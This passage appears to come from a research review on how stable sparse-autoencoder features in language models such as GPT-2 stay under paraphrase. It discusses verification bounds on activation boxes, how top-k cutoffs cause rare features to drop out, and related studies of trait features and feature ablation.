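A bound of 50 is still very loose. The boxes at this layer have a median radius of 0.69, so the guaranteed error is more than 70 times the variation that the rewordings cause. The benefit of retraining depends on the size of the region. With balls of radius 0.1, retraining on regions of that size cut the median bound from 320 to 95, but at radius 0.01 the bound rose from 11 to 30. The overlap measure is also hard to interpret for the retrained autoencoder, because if only 14 features are active, a list of the top 20 must include some inactive ones.

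The guarantees also start from hidden activations rather than from the text. Ladner and Althoff built each layer's box from the activations of the rewordings they had tried, not by propagating a set of possible inputs through the model. A new rewording may therefore fall outside the box, and then no guarantee applies. They propose to connect the layers by proving that everything in one layer's box lands inside the next layer's box. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the boxes are about five times too small for this. Larger boxes would make each proof harder, so it is unclear whether the plan can work without also retraining the language model.

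### Stability under real paraphrases

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases instead of boxes. They trained autoencoders that keep only the k strongest features of each hidden state at layer 8 of GPT-2, and measured how often a feature that was active for the original text was also active for its paraphrase. Features active at least half the time remained active in 96 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the autoencoder. For rare features, active between 0.5 and 5 percent of the time, the share was 59 to 65 percent.

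The raw rate understates how well rare features survive paraphrasing. A feature that is active half the time would be active for about half of all unrelated texts, but a rare one would be active for at most 5 percent of them. Its rate after a paraphrase is therefore at least 12 times what chance would give. Rare features clearly follow something that survives rewording, although they disappear more than a third of the time.

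Many of the losses come from the cutoff. When Huang and colleagues raised k from 32 to 128, the stability of rare features fell from 64.5 to 49.7 percent, even though reconstruction became more accurate. Features just above the cutoff disappeared in 94.1 percent of cases, compared with 0.6 percent for those furthest above it. When neighbouring features are almost as strong, a tiny change in strength can push a feature out of the list. The top 20 in Ladner and Althoff's test has the same kind of cutoff, so small changes in rank may account for some of the overlap lost there. Huang and colleagues raised the stability of rare features by 8.8 percentage points with a training objective that keeps active features ranked above their closest competitors.

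Two other studies suggest that features can be stable on average while individual ones vary. *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) selected features that respond to personality traits, then had a language model paraphrase all 500 pairs of texts for each trait. The selected features still met the original criteria, but some were much more specific than others. The conscientiousness feature was active in 349 texts that express the trait and 20 that do not, while the openness feature was active in 208 that do and 113 that do not. These are totals, so a feature could respond to different texts after the paraphrase and still meet the criteria.

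*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) removed single features from a language model to measure how much its answer weakened on a task of working out which of two people receives an object. With new places and objects in the sentences, the effects were similar on average, but they became slightly stronger for the features linked to the names Jane, Tom and Carol, and weaker for those linked to Adam and Sid.
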